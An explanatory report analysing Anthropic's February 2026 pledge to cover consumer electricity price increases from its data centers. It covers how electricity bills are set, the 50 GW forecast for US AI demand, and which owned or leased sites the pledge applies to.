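# Anthropic's promise to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centers

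## What Anthropic promised and how electricity bills are set

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI chatbot Claude, promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for US consumers. A data center is a building or campus full of computers, and AI companies need very large ones to train and run their models. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that training a single leading model will soon require gigawatts of power (a gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 megawatts), and that the US AI sector will need at least 50 GW of capacity over the next several years. The company argued that AI firms should not leave American ratepayers "to pick up the tab". Ratepayers are the households, shops and other customers who pay a utility for electricity.

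In the year before the promise, the average household's electricity bill rose by nearly 10%, according to federal data in KOAA's *Amid rising power bills, Anthropic vows to cover costs*. Local opposition to data centers was also growing. Reuters's *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* (2026) described communities worried about electricity bills, land and water. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026) reported that New York senators had just introduced a bill to halt new data center permits. By then, Microsoft and OpenAI had already made similar pledges.

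### The four commitments

Anthropic's most definite commitment is to pay for 100% of the upgrades needed to connect its data centers to the grid, including new or larger lines, substations and other equipment. It will pay through higher monthly electricity charges, which will cover any share of the cost that would otherwise be passed on to other consumers.

Anthropic promised to "work to bring net-new power generation online" to match its data centers' needs. Net-new generation is supply that would not exist, or would have shut down, without the buyer. Reuters reported that the company meant new supply rather than credits or contracts for existing capacity. Where the new supply is not yet running, Anthropic promised to work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" its data centers' demand-driven price effects, which are the increases in the price everyone pays when new demand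 tightens the market.

Anthropic also says it is investing in tools for running the grid more efficiently and in curtailment systems, which temporarily cut a data center's draw from the grid when demand peaks. Its last commitment, to the communities where it builds, may matter a good deal to them but does not determine who pays for grid equipment such as substations. The company expects its current projects to create hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of construction jobs, and it promises to use water-efficient cooling and work with local leaders.

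### What the wording commits Anthropic to

The announcement opens with an unconditional promise: "Anthropic will cover electricity price increases that consumers face from our data centers." Further down, Anthropic says it "will pay" for grid upgrades, and anyone who sees the utility's invoice can check whether it did. But it says only that it will "work to" bring new power plants online, so it could keep that promise even if it tried and failed to finish one.

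Anthropic's promise to "estimate and cover" price increases is fairly firm about covering them, but the amount depends on an estimate. Anthropic did not name an expert, a method or a date, or say how the money would reach households. It also did not say how many megawatts it would curtail or for how many hours. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, it says it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices, which does not yet commit it to anything.

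Anthropic could do everything on its list and still not keep the promise in its headline. For example, a new plant could open on schedule while local prices stay high, perhaps because the plant runs at the wrong hours or sits behind a congested line. The headline covers that increase, but the list does not, because Anthropic offered to estimate and cover price effects where new generation is not online. Or the utility and the experts might never agree on an estimate, in which case Anthropic would have worked with them, as it said it would, and consumers would have received nothing. It seems fairer to hold the company to the headline, since it put that sentence first, and to treat the list as the means it chose, though a more lenient reader would take the list as the definition of the promise.

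Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told NBC News that the costs of AI models should fall on Anthropic and not on citizens, according to the paraphrase in The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. TechRadar's *AI companies shouldn’t leave American ratepayers to pick up the tab* quotes him as looking forward to "working with communities, local governments, and the Administration to get this right". Neither remark narrows the wording of the promise or puts a figure on it.

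Reuters described Anthropic's promise accurately, but some other press accounts did not. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, wrote that Anthropic would cover "the full cost of the electricity used by its data centers", which every customer already does. If a data center buys $500 million of electricity in a year and its arrival adds $40 million to everyone else's bills, it already owes the $500 million, and the promise is to cover the $40 million. Plautz also wrote that outside experts would calculate the cost of grid upgrades, but Anthropic asked them to estimate price effects, which is harder. A TechRadar subheading referred to helping citizens lower their energy bills, but covering an increase that Anthropic caused only keeps bills where they would have been without it.

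### What a household pays for

To cancel a price increase, someone has to find it in an electricity bill, which has several parts that different bodies set in different ways.

Part of an electricity bill pays power plants. In some regions, this part includes an energy charge for the electricity they produce and a capacity charge for being available when demand is highest, whether or not they run much. The bill also covers transmission, the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances, and distribution, the local network of poles, wires and transformers that delivers it to customers. The rest is taxes, fees and the cost of programs such as bill assistance for poor households. Generation is the largest component of the price, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*.

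In 2025 US households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial customers 8.62 cents. The U.S. Energy Information Administration attributes the gap mostly to delivery. It says large users cost less to serve because they take power at higher voltages, and that they pay close to the wholesale price. The wholesale price is what utilities and other suppliers pay when they buy from power plants. Traders quote it in dollars per megawatt-hour, and $10 per megawatt-hour equals one cent per kilowatt-hour.

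Dollar figures for these parts are available for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale market across 13 states, mostly between New Jersey and Illinois. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor that watches this market for abuse, publishes the market's costs. The figures in the table come from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) and compare the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

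| Part of the bill | Who sets it in a market region | Who sets it under a monopoly utility | PJM, first half of 2025 ($/MWh) | PJM, first half of 2026 ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Wholesale auctions, under federal rules | State commission | 49.21 | 72.68 |
| Capacity | Capacity auction, where the region has one | State commission, usually with no separate charge | 6.39 | 19.61 |
| Transmission | Federal regulator | Mostly the state commission, within the retail rate | 18.82 | 19.88 |
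| Distribution | State commission | State commission | Not in the wholesale price | Not in the wholesale price |

Smaller items bring the 2026 total to $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The total excludes distribution because it is a local cost that wholesale buyers don't pay. Distribution is also probably the part of the bill that a very large data center affects least, since the biggest users can take power directly from the transmission system.

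### Who sets the prices

Since the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has regulated wholesale sales and transmission between states, while the states have kept control of retail rates, local distribution and most decisions about which plants to build. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025, updated August 2026) lists the exceptions. Texas runs a wholesale market within the state, where FERC does not control rates. Local governments generally oversee the utilities they own, and members or their elected boards oversee electric cooperatives. A data center that buys from either kind of utility may therefore never come before a state commission.

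About three-quarters of Americans get their power from investor-owned utilities, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. These are private companies with a monopoly in their territory, and in exchange a state commission controls their prices. To collect more money, a utility files a rate case showing the commission what it has spent or plans to spend. The commission decides which costs customers should bear and how much profit the utility may earn, and the total is divided among households, businesses and industry. Each class of customer is supposed to pay the costs it causes, but a transformer or power line serves many customers at once, so someone has to choose a formula for dividing its cost.

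In much of the Southeast, Northwest and Southwest, where there is no regional market operator, the utility generally owns power plants as well as wires. Households there pay the utility a rate that covers generating, transmitting and delivering electricity. A new data center affects that rate mainly through what the utility builds or buys to serve it, and the commission reviews those costs before allowing them into bills.

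In market regions, that chain is split up. The wires are still a regulated monopoly, but separate companies own many of the power plants and compete to sell their output. A market operator such as PJM takes their offers, runs the auctions and keeps supply and demand in balance, but it doesn't own power plants or bill households. The companies that supply households buy electricity in the wholesale market and pass the cost on.

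New Jersey shows how this works. A 1999 state law made utilities list generation, transmission and distribution separately in their rates. A household can choose its own supplier or take default service from the local distribution company, which buys power from suppliers chosen by auction under the state commission's oversight. Either way, the supplier needs energy and capacity from PJM. New Jersey customers are therefore "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's wholesale market, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the commission. PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in mid-2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20% in 2025. The report attributes part of that rise to the capacity market. Although the state commission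 might refuse a utility's request for a substation, it could not have refused the new capacity price, because FERC has authority over the auction rules.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration notes that the generation part of a retail price tends to lag behind wholesale fuel costs, and that the length of the lag depends on customers' contracts. A data center may raise wholesale prices one year and household bills the next, so payments that stop when wholesale prices fall could stop too early.

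### How a data center raises other people's bills

Anthropic named two ways a data center can raise electricity prices in its announcement. The data center may need expensive new grid equipment whose cost other customers share, and its demand may push up the market price of power for everyone.

When a utility builds a line or substation for a data center, it adds the expense to its other costs and recovers the total from its customers through their rates over many years. Unless the rules assign the expense to the data center, households pay part of it. In PJM, for example, customers in seven states are covering $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades from 2022 to 2024 that serve data centers, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. Most of those customers will never use the data centers or live near them. Their share appears on the bill as a slightly higher transmission charge that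 isn't linked to any particular data center.

A large new customer raises electricity bills if serving it costs more than it pays, and can lower them if serving it costs less. Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. A data center then buys another 2 billion at the same rate, paying $200 million a year. If serving it adds $100 million to yearly costs, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents, because the existing costs are spread over more sales. If serving it adds $300 million, above the $200 million break-even point, the price rises to about 10.8 cents. In the United States, growth in a state's electricity use has tended to go with falling prices, according to the National Academies' *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, which singles out PJM as an exception.

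New demand can raise electricity prices even when it requires no new power lines. In an energy auction, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until it has enough electricity, and the last plant it needs sets the price that all sellers receive. If new demand brings in a more expensive plant, the price rises for all the electricity sold at that moment, including what households use. Capacity auctions work the same way. When demand is close to the available supply, a modest increase can raise the price a lot.

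PJM again has the clearest example of the size of the effect. Wholesale power there cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and Monitoring Analytics calculated that it would have cost $103.40 without data center load in the relevant capacity auctions. The difference, about $11, is an increase of 10.7 percent. The monitor calls it a 9.7 percent increase, but that figure is the difference as a share of the higher price. If suppliers passed on the full difference at a flat rate, a household using 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month more.

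That estimate covers all existing and forecast data centers in PJM, and Anthropic's share would be a fraction of it. The estimate also counts only capacity market costs. Utility Dive (2026), which reports a similar figure of $10.48 for the first seven months of the year, notes that this excludes any effect data centers had on energy or transmission prices. Energy accounted for about 61% of the increase in PJM's total wholesale cost between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Much of that increase came in January 2026, when energy cost $155.39 per megawatt-hour. The price did not exceed $83 in any other month of that half-year. Data centers may have contributed to the January spike, but the $11 estimate excludes energy prices.

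Data centers have not caused every recent increase in electricity prices. A Congressional Research Service report shows that the average household price rose by a third between 2019 and 2025, from 13.01 to 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but by only about 6% after inflation. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in 29 states. The report attributes most of the change to natural gas prices and growing spending on transmission and distribution. Some of the transmission spending serves data centers, but much of the spending on the grid replaces old equipment. A household whose bill has risen by $20 a month can't tell from the bill how much of the increase Anthropic has promised to cover.

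Working that out requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what prices would have been without the data center. This is the practical reason Anthropic's verbs differ. A substation comes with an invoice, which the company can promise to pay in full without knowing the amount in advance. There is no invoice for the higher prices caused by a tighter market. The added cost is spread over millions of bills and has to be estimated.

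Anthropic's two routes also fit market regions better than monopoly ones. Suppose a monopoly utility in the Southeast builds a gas plant largely to serve one data center. A commission order adds the plant's cost, and the utility's profit on it, to household rates. The plant is not a grid upgrade, and households there do not buy power in an auction whose price the data center could push up. The headline promise clearly covers the rate increase, but Anthropic has not yet said whether the phrase "demand-driven price effects" does too.

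## The forecast of 50 gigawatts for US AI

The 50 GW figure in the February 2026 announcement comes from *Build AI in America*, a policy report Anthropic published in July 2025. Anthropic wrote there that the United States was on track to need at least 50 GW of electric capacity for AI by 2028. In the announcement, it replaced the 2028 date with "over the next several years". This version is harder to prove wrong, because a need for 50 GW in 2031 would arguably satisfy it.

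Both versions refer to the total capacity that US AI will need, including data centers already running, not to 50 GW of additional capacity. The difference was small in August 2025, when US AI capacity was only about 5 GW according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, but it grows as more data centers open. The figure also covers every AI company in the country, not just Anthropic.

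### How Anthropic arrived at 50 GW

Anthropic listed several outside estimates and concluded that together they implied at least 50 GW. It did not show a calculation, but a reader can work one out.

Anthropic took its forecast from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers. In 2024, the firm forecast about 80 GW for AI worldwide by 2028, including 56 GW in the United States. That forecast counts only "critical IT power", which SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* defines as the capacity available to computers and network equipment. It excludes cooling and other building systems. In the firm's example, the whole building draws 1.25 times as much power as the machines inside it. At that ratio, a US total of 56 GW for machines would require about 70 GW for the buildings as a whole.

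The policy research organization RAND projected that AI would need 117 GW worldwide by 2028. Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. The International Energy Agency estimates that share at 45%, which would make the US part of RAND's figure about 53 GW. RAND assumed that the supply of AI chips would keep growing exponentially. In its February 2025 newsletter, it projected 68 GW for 2027 and 327 GW for 2030, or nearly 70% growth a year.

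Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's range of 74 to 132 GW covers all US data centers, including those that do no AI work. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2028. It converted that energy into capacity by assuming that data centers use half of their capacity on average. Anthropic said that AI would take the bulk of that capacity. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), attributes 55% of data center electricity in 2030 to AI servers. Applying that share to the older range gives 41 to 73 GW for AI.

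"At least 50" is therefore toward the low end of the estimates Anthropic chose, which makes it look cautious. But all of those estimates rest on forecasts of how many chips and servers manufacturers will ship, so they could easily all be wrong at once. Such forecasts had also changed a lot in a short time. One from 2023, which Anthropic cited, put AI's worldwide need in 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW. Anthropic also described 50 GW as what the country must be ready to operate to keep pace with global AI growth, so the figure is partly a goal.

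Anthropic also estimated the total from the power needed for a single training run. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for one run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If four or five US companies each use 5 GW, training the leading models will take 20 to 25 GW. Many experts expected inference, which is running finished models for users, to need at least as much power as training, for a total of at least 40 to 50 GW.

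The weak step is the 5 GW figure. EPRI projected that the largest training runs would need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and more than 4 GW only in 2030. RAND expected up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. In November 2026, the largest planned site tracked by the research group Epoch AI (2026) was a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, due to have about 2.3 GW for its computers when completed in 2028. A company can split a training run between sites, so the size of the largest site does not set a firm limit on the size of a run. Still, Anthropic's forecast seems to have been about two years too early.

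Smaller training runs lower the total less than one might expect, because inference has grown. If five companies each used 2 GW to train leading models, they would need 10 GW in total. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use roughly 20% by 2030. If the share is roughly a quarter in 2028, 10 GW of training implies about 40 GW for all AI.

Anthropic has an interest in a high, near-term forecast because it supports the argument in *Build AI in America* for faster permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. The report's proposals include letting companies build on federal land and shortening environmental reviews. Anthropic reasoned that a gigawatt-scale training site would need its approvals by 2026 to run by 2028. A forecast of 50 GW for 2030 would have made the case for faster permits less urgent. The company's interest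 doesn't make the forecast wrong, and forecasters who do not build AI models have since published higher ones. Anthropic also argued in the July 2025 report that if the federal government approved new transmission lines itself, it could make developers, rather than ratepayers, pay for them.

### How much electricity 50 GW would use

A data center's capacity is the most power it can draw at once, and its yearly electricity use depends on how much of that capacity it uses on average. At an average of 80%, 50 GW of data centers would use about 350 TWh a year (50 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). Smith and colleagues estimate that all US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption, which implies a national total of about 4,085 TWh. At 350 TWh, AI alone would use the equivalent of 8.6% of that total.

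The 80% figure is probably too high. SemiAnalysis used it in an example for the computers in a single AI cluster, while Berkeley Lab's 50% is the share of requested grid capacity that data centers use. Data centers keep some of that capacity in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. Companies also size their inference servers for peak demand, so the servers are much less busy the rest of the time. At 50%, the same 50 GW would use about 219 TWh, or 5.4% of current consumption.

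Whether the grid can cope depends more on the hours of highest demand, when AI data centers might draw close to their full capacity. Epoch AI puts New York State's peak demand at about 31 GW, so 50 GW is more than one and a half times that. EPRI puts the capacity of all US power plants at roughly 1,300 GW, of which 50 GW is nearly 4%, but not every plant is available at the peak. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country adds barely 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on when demand is highest. Fifty gigawatts would take more than three years of those additions, leaving none for new factories or homes.

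### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW worldwide, including cooling and other overhead, if all the chips ran at full power at the same time. EPRI reports that the United States accounts for 45% of electricity use in all data centers and 75% of computing power in a public dataset of large AI clusters. Applying those shares to the 30 GW gives a US total of 14 to 23 GW. Capacity would have to grow by roughly 30 to 55% a year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports faster recent growth, with data center power requirements roughly doubling every year. The starting point may be too high, however, because some chips sold late in 2025 were probably not yet running.

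Construction is less advanced than the announcements suggest. *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) reports that Stargate, the $500 billion data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026. Six more US sites were under construction, and the paper projects more than 9 GW by 2029. For US data centers of all kinds, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030.

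Most forecasters have raised their estimates. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) put US data centers at 118 GW in 2030, 52% more than the firm had forecast seven months before. S&P Global raised its forecast from 117.1 GW to 183.2 GW within a year. The table compares these with forecasts for AI alone. Smith and colleagues' figure for 2028 is 464 TWh, which converts to 106 GW at the 50% utilization they assume for 2030.

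| Forecast | Published | What it counts | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025 | AI | At least 50 GW | Not given |
| EPRI | August 2025 | AI | Not given | Over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | AI, if the trend continues | Not given | Up to 100 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | All data centers | 106 GW | 148 GW |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | All data centers | Not given | 118 GW |
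| S&P Global | April 2026 | All data centers, including cryptocurrency mining | Not given | 183 GW |

Berkeley Lab's update best supports Anthropic's original date. If AI accounts for half of the 106 GW, it will have 53 GW in 2028. BloombergNEF's forecast suggests a later date. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that AI will use nearly half of the capacity in that forecast, and if that share holds in 2030, AI will have a little under 59 GW then. EPRI projects just over 50 GW in 2030, but its estimates range from 30 GW if growth in AI investment slows sharply to 70 GW if chip production expands as fast as it can. US AI seems likely to reach 50 GW between 2028 and 2030, which fits the February wording but may not fit the July wording.

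A shortage of power could delay the growth to 50 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that by 2027 the grid as a whole will have no spare capacity for new loads once operators set aside required reserves. They describe utilities that agree to supply a data center in 2027, then postpone it to 2029 because transformers and other equipment are unavailable. They expect on-site generation, power plants that serve a data center directly, to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. If they are right, 50 GW of AI capacity would add much less than 50 GW of demand to the grid.

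### The dispute over inflated forecasts

A developer in a hurry can ask several utilities to serve the same project and build wherever power is available first, so each utility may include the project in its own forecast. Other requests come from speculators who hope to secure a site with power and sell it. TechYes' *Ai electricity demand inflated forecast report* quotes a finding that these speculators are "flooding the market". An analyst at SemiAnalysis estimated that AI companies have requested roughly 1,000 GW from the US grid, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). That is more than three-quarters of the combined capacity of all US power plants. Even S&P Global's forecast for 2030 is less than a fifth of the amount requested.

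Some of this double counting may have reached official forecasts. Smith and colleagues compared their estimate with the national forecast of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. If NERC assumed the same data center demand as they do, its forecast would require all other US electricity use to grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030, or about 3.7% a year. Total US demand grew by less than 1% a year over the past two decades. Electric vehicles and new factories will account for some of the difference, but NERC's forecast may also include many data centers that Berkeley Lab does not expect to exist.

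The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, rejects the charge that the projections are hype. It points out that US data centers used 224 TWh in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2018. That is good evidence of growth, but it cannot show that the projects now waiting for a connection are real. The association itself projects 426 TWh for 2030, about a third less than Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh, so one can believe in rapid growth and still doubt the larger forecasts.

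How much double counting affects a forecast depends on what the forecaster counts. Utilities and some analysts start from proposed projects. Berkeley Lab starts from shipments of servers and chips, which avoids counting projects that have not yet found a power supplier. Forecasts from the two approaches have recently diverged. BloombergNEF said the biggest reason for its higher forecast was a 101 GW increase in announced projects, and EPRI's newer estimates rose by 60% because of many new announcements, according to Quartz (2026). Berkeley Lab's figure for 2028 stayed in the middle of the range it published in 2024.

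Anthropic's 50 GW estimate is based mainly on chip forecasts, so it is inflated little by duplicate requests to utilities, which occur when a developer asks for power in several states for chips it can install in only one. Smith and colleagues warn that chip forecasts become much less certain beyond the six months to two years for which customers have already placed orders. For lack of better data, the forecasts also count every custom-designed AI chip in the world as if it were in the United States.

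Forecasting too much demand leads utilities to overbuild at ratepayers' expense, and forecasting too little raises the risk of blackouts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that FERC keep a national database of proposed data centers, which would let planners identify duplicate proposals.

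In PJM, an inflated forecast can also raise bills before anyone builds anything, because the capacity auction buys supply in advance to meet forecast demand. Ostrovsky reports that some industry observers blame PJM's recent price increases more on its forecasts than on actual data center demand. They point to Texas, where data centers are also multiplying but prices depend less on forecasts and have risen much less. The comparison does not settle the matter, because Texas has no capacity market and differs from PJM in other ways, but if the observers are even partly right, some households are already paying for data centers that will never open.

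## Which data centers the promise covers

In its February announcement, Anthropic said it makes the commitments directly where it works with partners "to develop data centers for handling our own workloads", meaning computing jobs such as training a model or answering a user's question. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it is "exploring further ways" to act.

Under this wording, coverage depends on whether a site was developed for Anthropic, regardless of who owns it. Some sites are hard to classify. If a cloud company builds a new campus and fills it with Anthropic's work, the campus is not an existing data center, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic "worked with" the cloud company to develop it. A landlord may also have started construction before Anthropic signed the lease, and Anthropic did not say how far along a building must be to count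 as existing.

### What Anthropic owns

When Anthropic announced the promise, a spokesperson told The Register that the commitments apply in places such as Mitchell County, Texas, and Niagara County, New York. The spokesperson added that the company also has a data center in southeast Louisiana. Briefly's *Anthropic says its datacenters won't spike your leccy bill*, a summary of The Register's article, calls all three sites "owned" and says the promise leaves out leased capacity. The summary is wrong about who owns the sites, and it makes the promise look narrower than it is.

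Anthropic (2025) had announced the Texas and New York sites three months earlier as part of a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack, which develops and runs AI data centers. Anthropic described the sites as "custom built for Anthropic". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called the project the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud company.

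But other companies own the buildings. In Louisiana the owner is Hut 8, which rents the site to Fluidstack under a 15-year lease worth about $7 billion. Google has agreed to pay if Fluidstack can't. The Texas site is probably Cipher Mining's Barber Lake campus in Mitchell County, and the New York site is probably TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in Niagara County. Both matches are based on the location and on Fluidstack's leases there, so they could be wrong.

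Anthropic doesn't own all of the chips either. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. One company may therefore own the building at a site, another may operate it and a third may own the chips, while Anthropic pays rent to use the site for its computing work.

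The company's accounts are consistent with this. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its public share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier.

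Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the capital cost of Amazon's 1,037 MW campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $39.3 billion. At that rate, $482 million would pay for about 13 MW, so the promise would cover almost nothing if "our data centers" meant only those Anthropic owns.

Under its newer approach, Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that these partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. The first such data center opened in 2026, and the prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. Anthropic expects this approach to account for a growing share of its spending on computing. The commitments should apply to these sites because, although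 leased, they are developed for Anthropic.

### Later statements about leased sites

Anthropic has since confirmed that a data center can be covered by the promise even if another company owns it. In August 2026 it announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centers, mainly in the United States at first, and provide them to Anthropic on long-term leases. Funds managed by the investment firm Macquarie will own Theseus together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. According to the joint press release (Macquarie, 2026), Anthropic will cover price increases that consumers "otherwise may face from these sites", in line with its earlier commitments.

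Anthropic does not appear to have moved beyond "exploring" for capacity in existing data centers in the ten months since February. The prospectus repeats the promise for "its data centers", in Global Data Center Hub's paraphrase. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) quotes a sentence from Anthropic's infrastructure policy page about adding geothermal, wind and solar power to the company's energy mix, but that sentence does not address who pays when Anthropic's work runs in someone else's data center.

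### The sites by type of contract

Much of Anthropic's computing comes from cloud companies. These companies own the data centers and chips that run Anthropic's models, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Google will receive at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. Augment reports that the Amazon agreement covers up to 5 GW.

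Most cloud capacity sits in buildings that serve many customers, but in New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, as part of a joint effort called Project Rainier. Amazon began clearing the land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, well before the promise. But Epoch AI reports that foundations for some of the next 14 buildings were visible only in May 2026, so those buildings can't fairly count as an existing data center in February. When they open, around March 2028, the campus will have about 1,925 MW for its computers. On a plain reading, Amazon is a partner developing them for Anthropic's workloads, which would put them under the promise. Anthropic hasn't said so, and it did not include Indiana among its examples.

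The clearest case of existing capacity is Colossus and Colossus II, two data centers in and around Memphis. SpaceX built them quickly for xAI, its AI unit and the maker of the chatbot Grok. askhoma.pages.dev's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* puts their combined capacity at more than 1 GW. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for access through May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Forlini reports that further deals by October raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion. Because SpaceX did not build Colossus for Anthropic, consumers near Memphis have only Anthropic's offer to explore further ways to address price increases.

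Anthropic's newer leases fall somewhere in between. Axios' *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion* describes a $9.1 billion lease at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale and leases near Waco, where the developers plan a 1.6 GW gas plant. Anthropic was also in talks over a campus near Cedar Creek, with a 710 MW gas plant, but had not signed. In Kentucky, Cape Fear Advisors report a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 MW, which TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a six-year deal for 460 MW at the Monarch Compute Campus of Nscale, an AI cloud company.

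In the table, "clearly" means Anthropic has named the place or the developer, and "may" means the wording seems to fit but Anthropic has not confirmed it. Sizes are for the computers alone where that figure is available. For two of the Texas campuses, the table instead gives the size of the planned power plant, which may differ a lot from the size of Anthropic's lease.

| Site | Size | Owner | Utility or grid region | Contract | Does the promise apply? |
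|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell County, Texas | About 168 MW | Probably Cipher Mining | Texas grid (ERCOT) | Custom-built, with Fluidstack | Clearly |
| Niagara County, New York | About 360 MW | Probably TeraWulf | New York grid (NYISO) | Custom-built, with Fluidstack | Clearly |
| Southeast Louisiana | 245 MW at first | Hut 8 | Entergy | 15-year lease to Fluidstack | Clearly |
| Theseus sites | Not announced | Macquarie funds and GIC | Not announced | Long-term leases of new sites | Clearly |
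| Rockdale, Texas | Not announced | Outside landlord | Texas grid | $9.1 billion lease | May |
| Near Waco, Texas | 1,600 MW plant | Outside landlord | Texas, with its own plant | Leases | May |
| Cedar Creek, Texas | 710 MW plant | Outside developer | Texas, with its own plant | Talks only | May, if Anthropic signs |
| Kentucky campus | About 401 MW | TeraWulf | Local monopoly utility | 20-year lease | May |
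| Monarch campus | 460 MW | Nscale | West Virginia | Six-year cloud deal | May |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW, rising to 1,925 MW | Amazon | Indiana Michigan Power, in PJM | Cloud, used by Anthropic | May |
| Colossus and Colossus II | Over 1,000 MW | SpaceX | Memphis area, mainly Tennessee Valley Authority | Access to existing capacity | No, only "exploring" |
| Other Amazon, Google and Microsoft sites | Not published by site | The cloud companies | Many | Cloud | No, unless developed for Anthropic |

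Louisiana is slightly less certain to be covered than Texas and New York, because the spokesperson gave those two as examples of where the commitments apply and then mentioned Louisiana in a separate sentence. But Anthropic would have had little reason to bring up Louisiana in that answer if the promise did not cover it.

### How much capacity the promise covers

Better Data Center Project counts 15 GW of computing capacity that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026. It could link only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of that to specific sites, which leaves at least 5.4 GW with no known location. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows Anthropic's capacity growing from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028, so most of the 15 GW is not yet running.

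Adding up the sites in the table gives a rough division. The sum uses the 2028 figure for New Carlisle, counts the whole Waco power plant as Anthropic's, and leaves out Cedar Creek and the sites without a published size.

| Does the promise apply? | Capacity | Share of 15 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.8 GW | 5% |
| May | 4.4 GW | 29% |
| No, only "exploring" | At least 1 GW | At least 7% |
| Site or size unknown | About 8.8 GW | 59% |

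The sites with a known size total about 6.2 GW, near the low end of Better Data Center Project's range. New Carlisle is the largest uncertainty among them, with more than twice the capacity of the Texas, New York and Louisiana sites combined. If every site marked "may" is covered, the promise applies to about 34% of the 15 GW. If all of them except New Carlisle are covered, it applies to about 22%.

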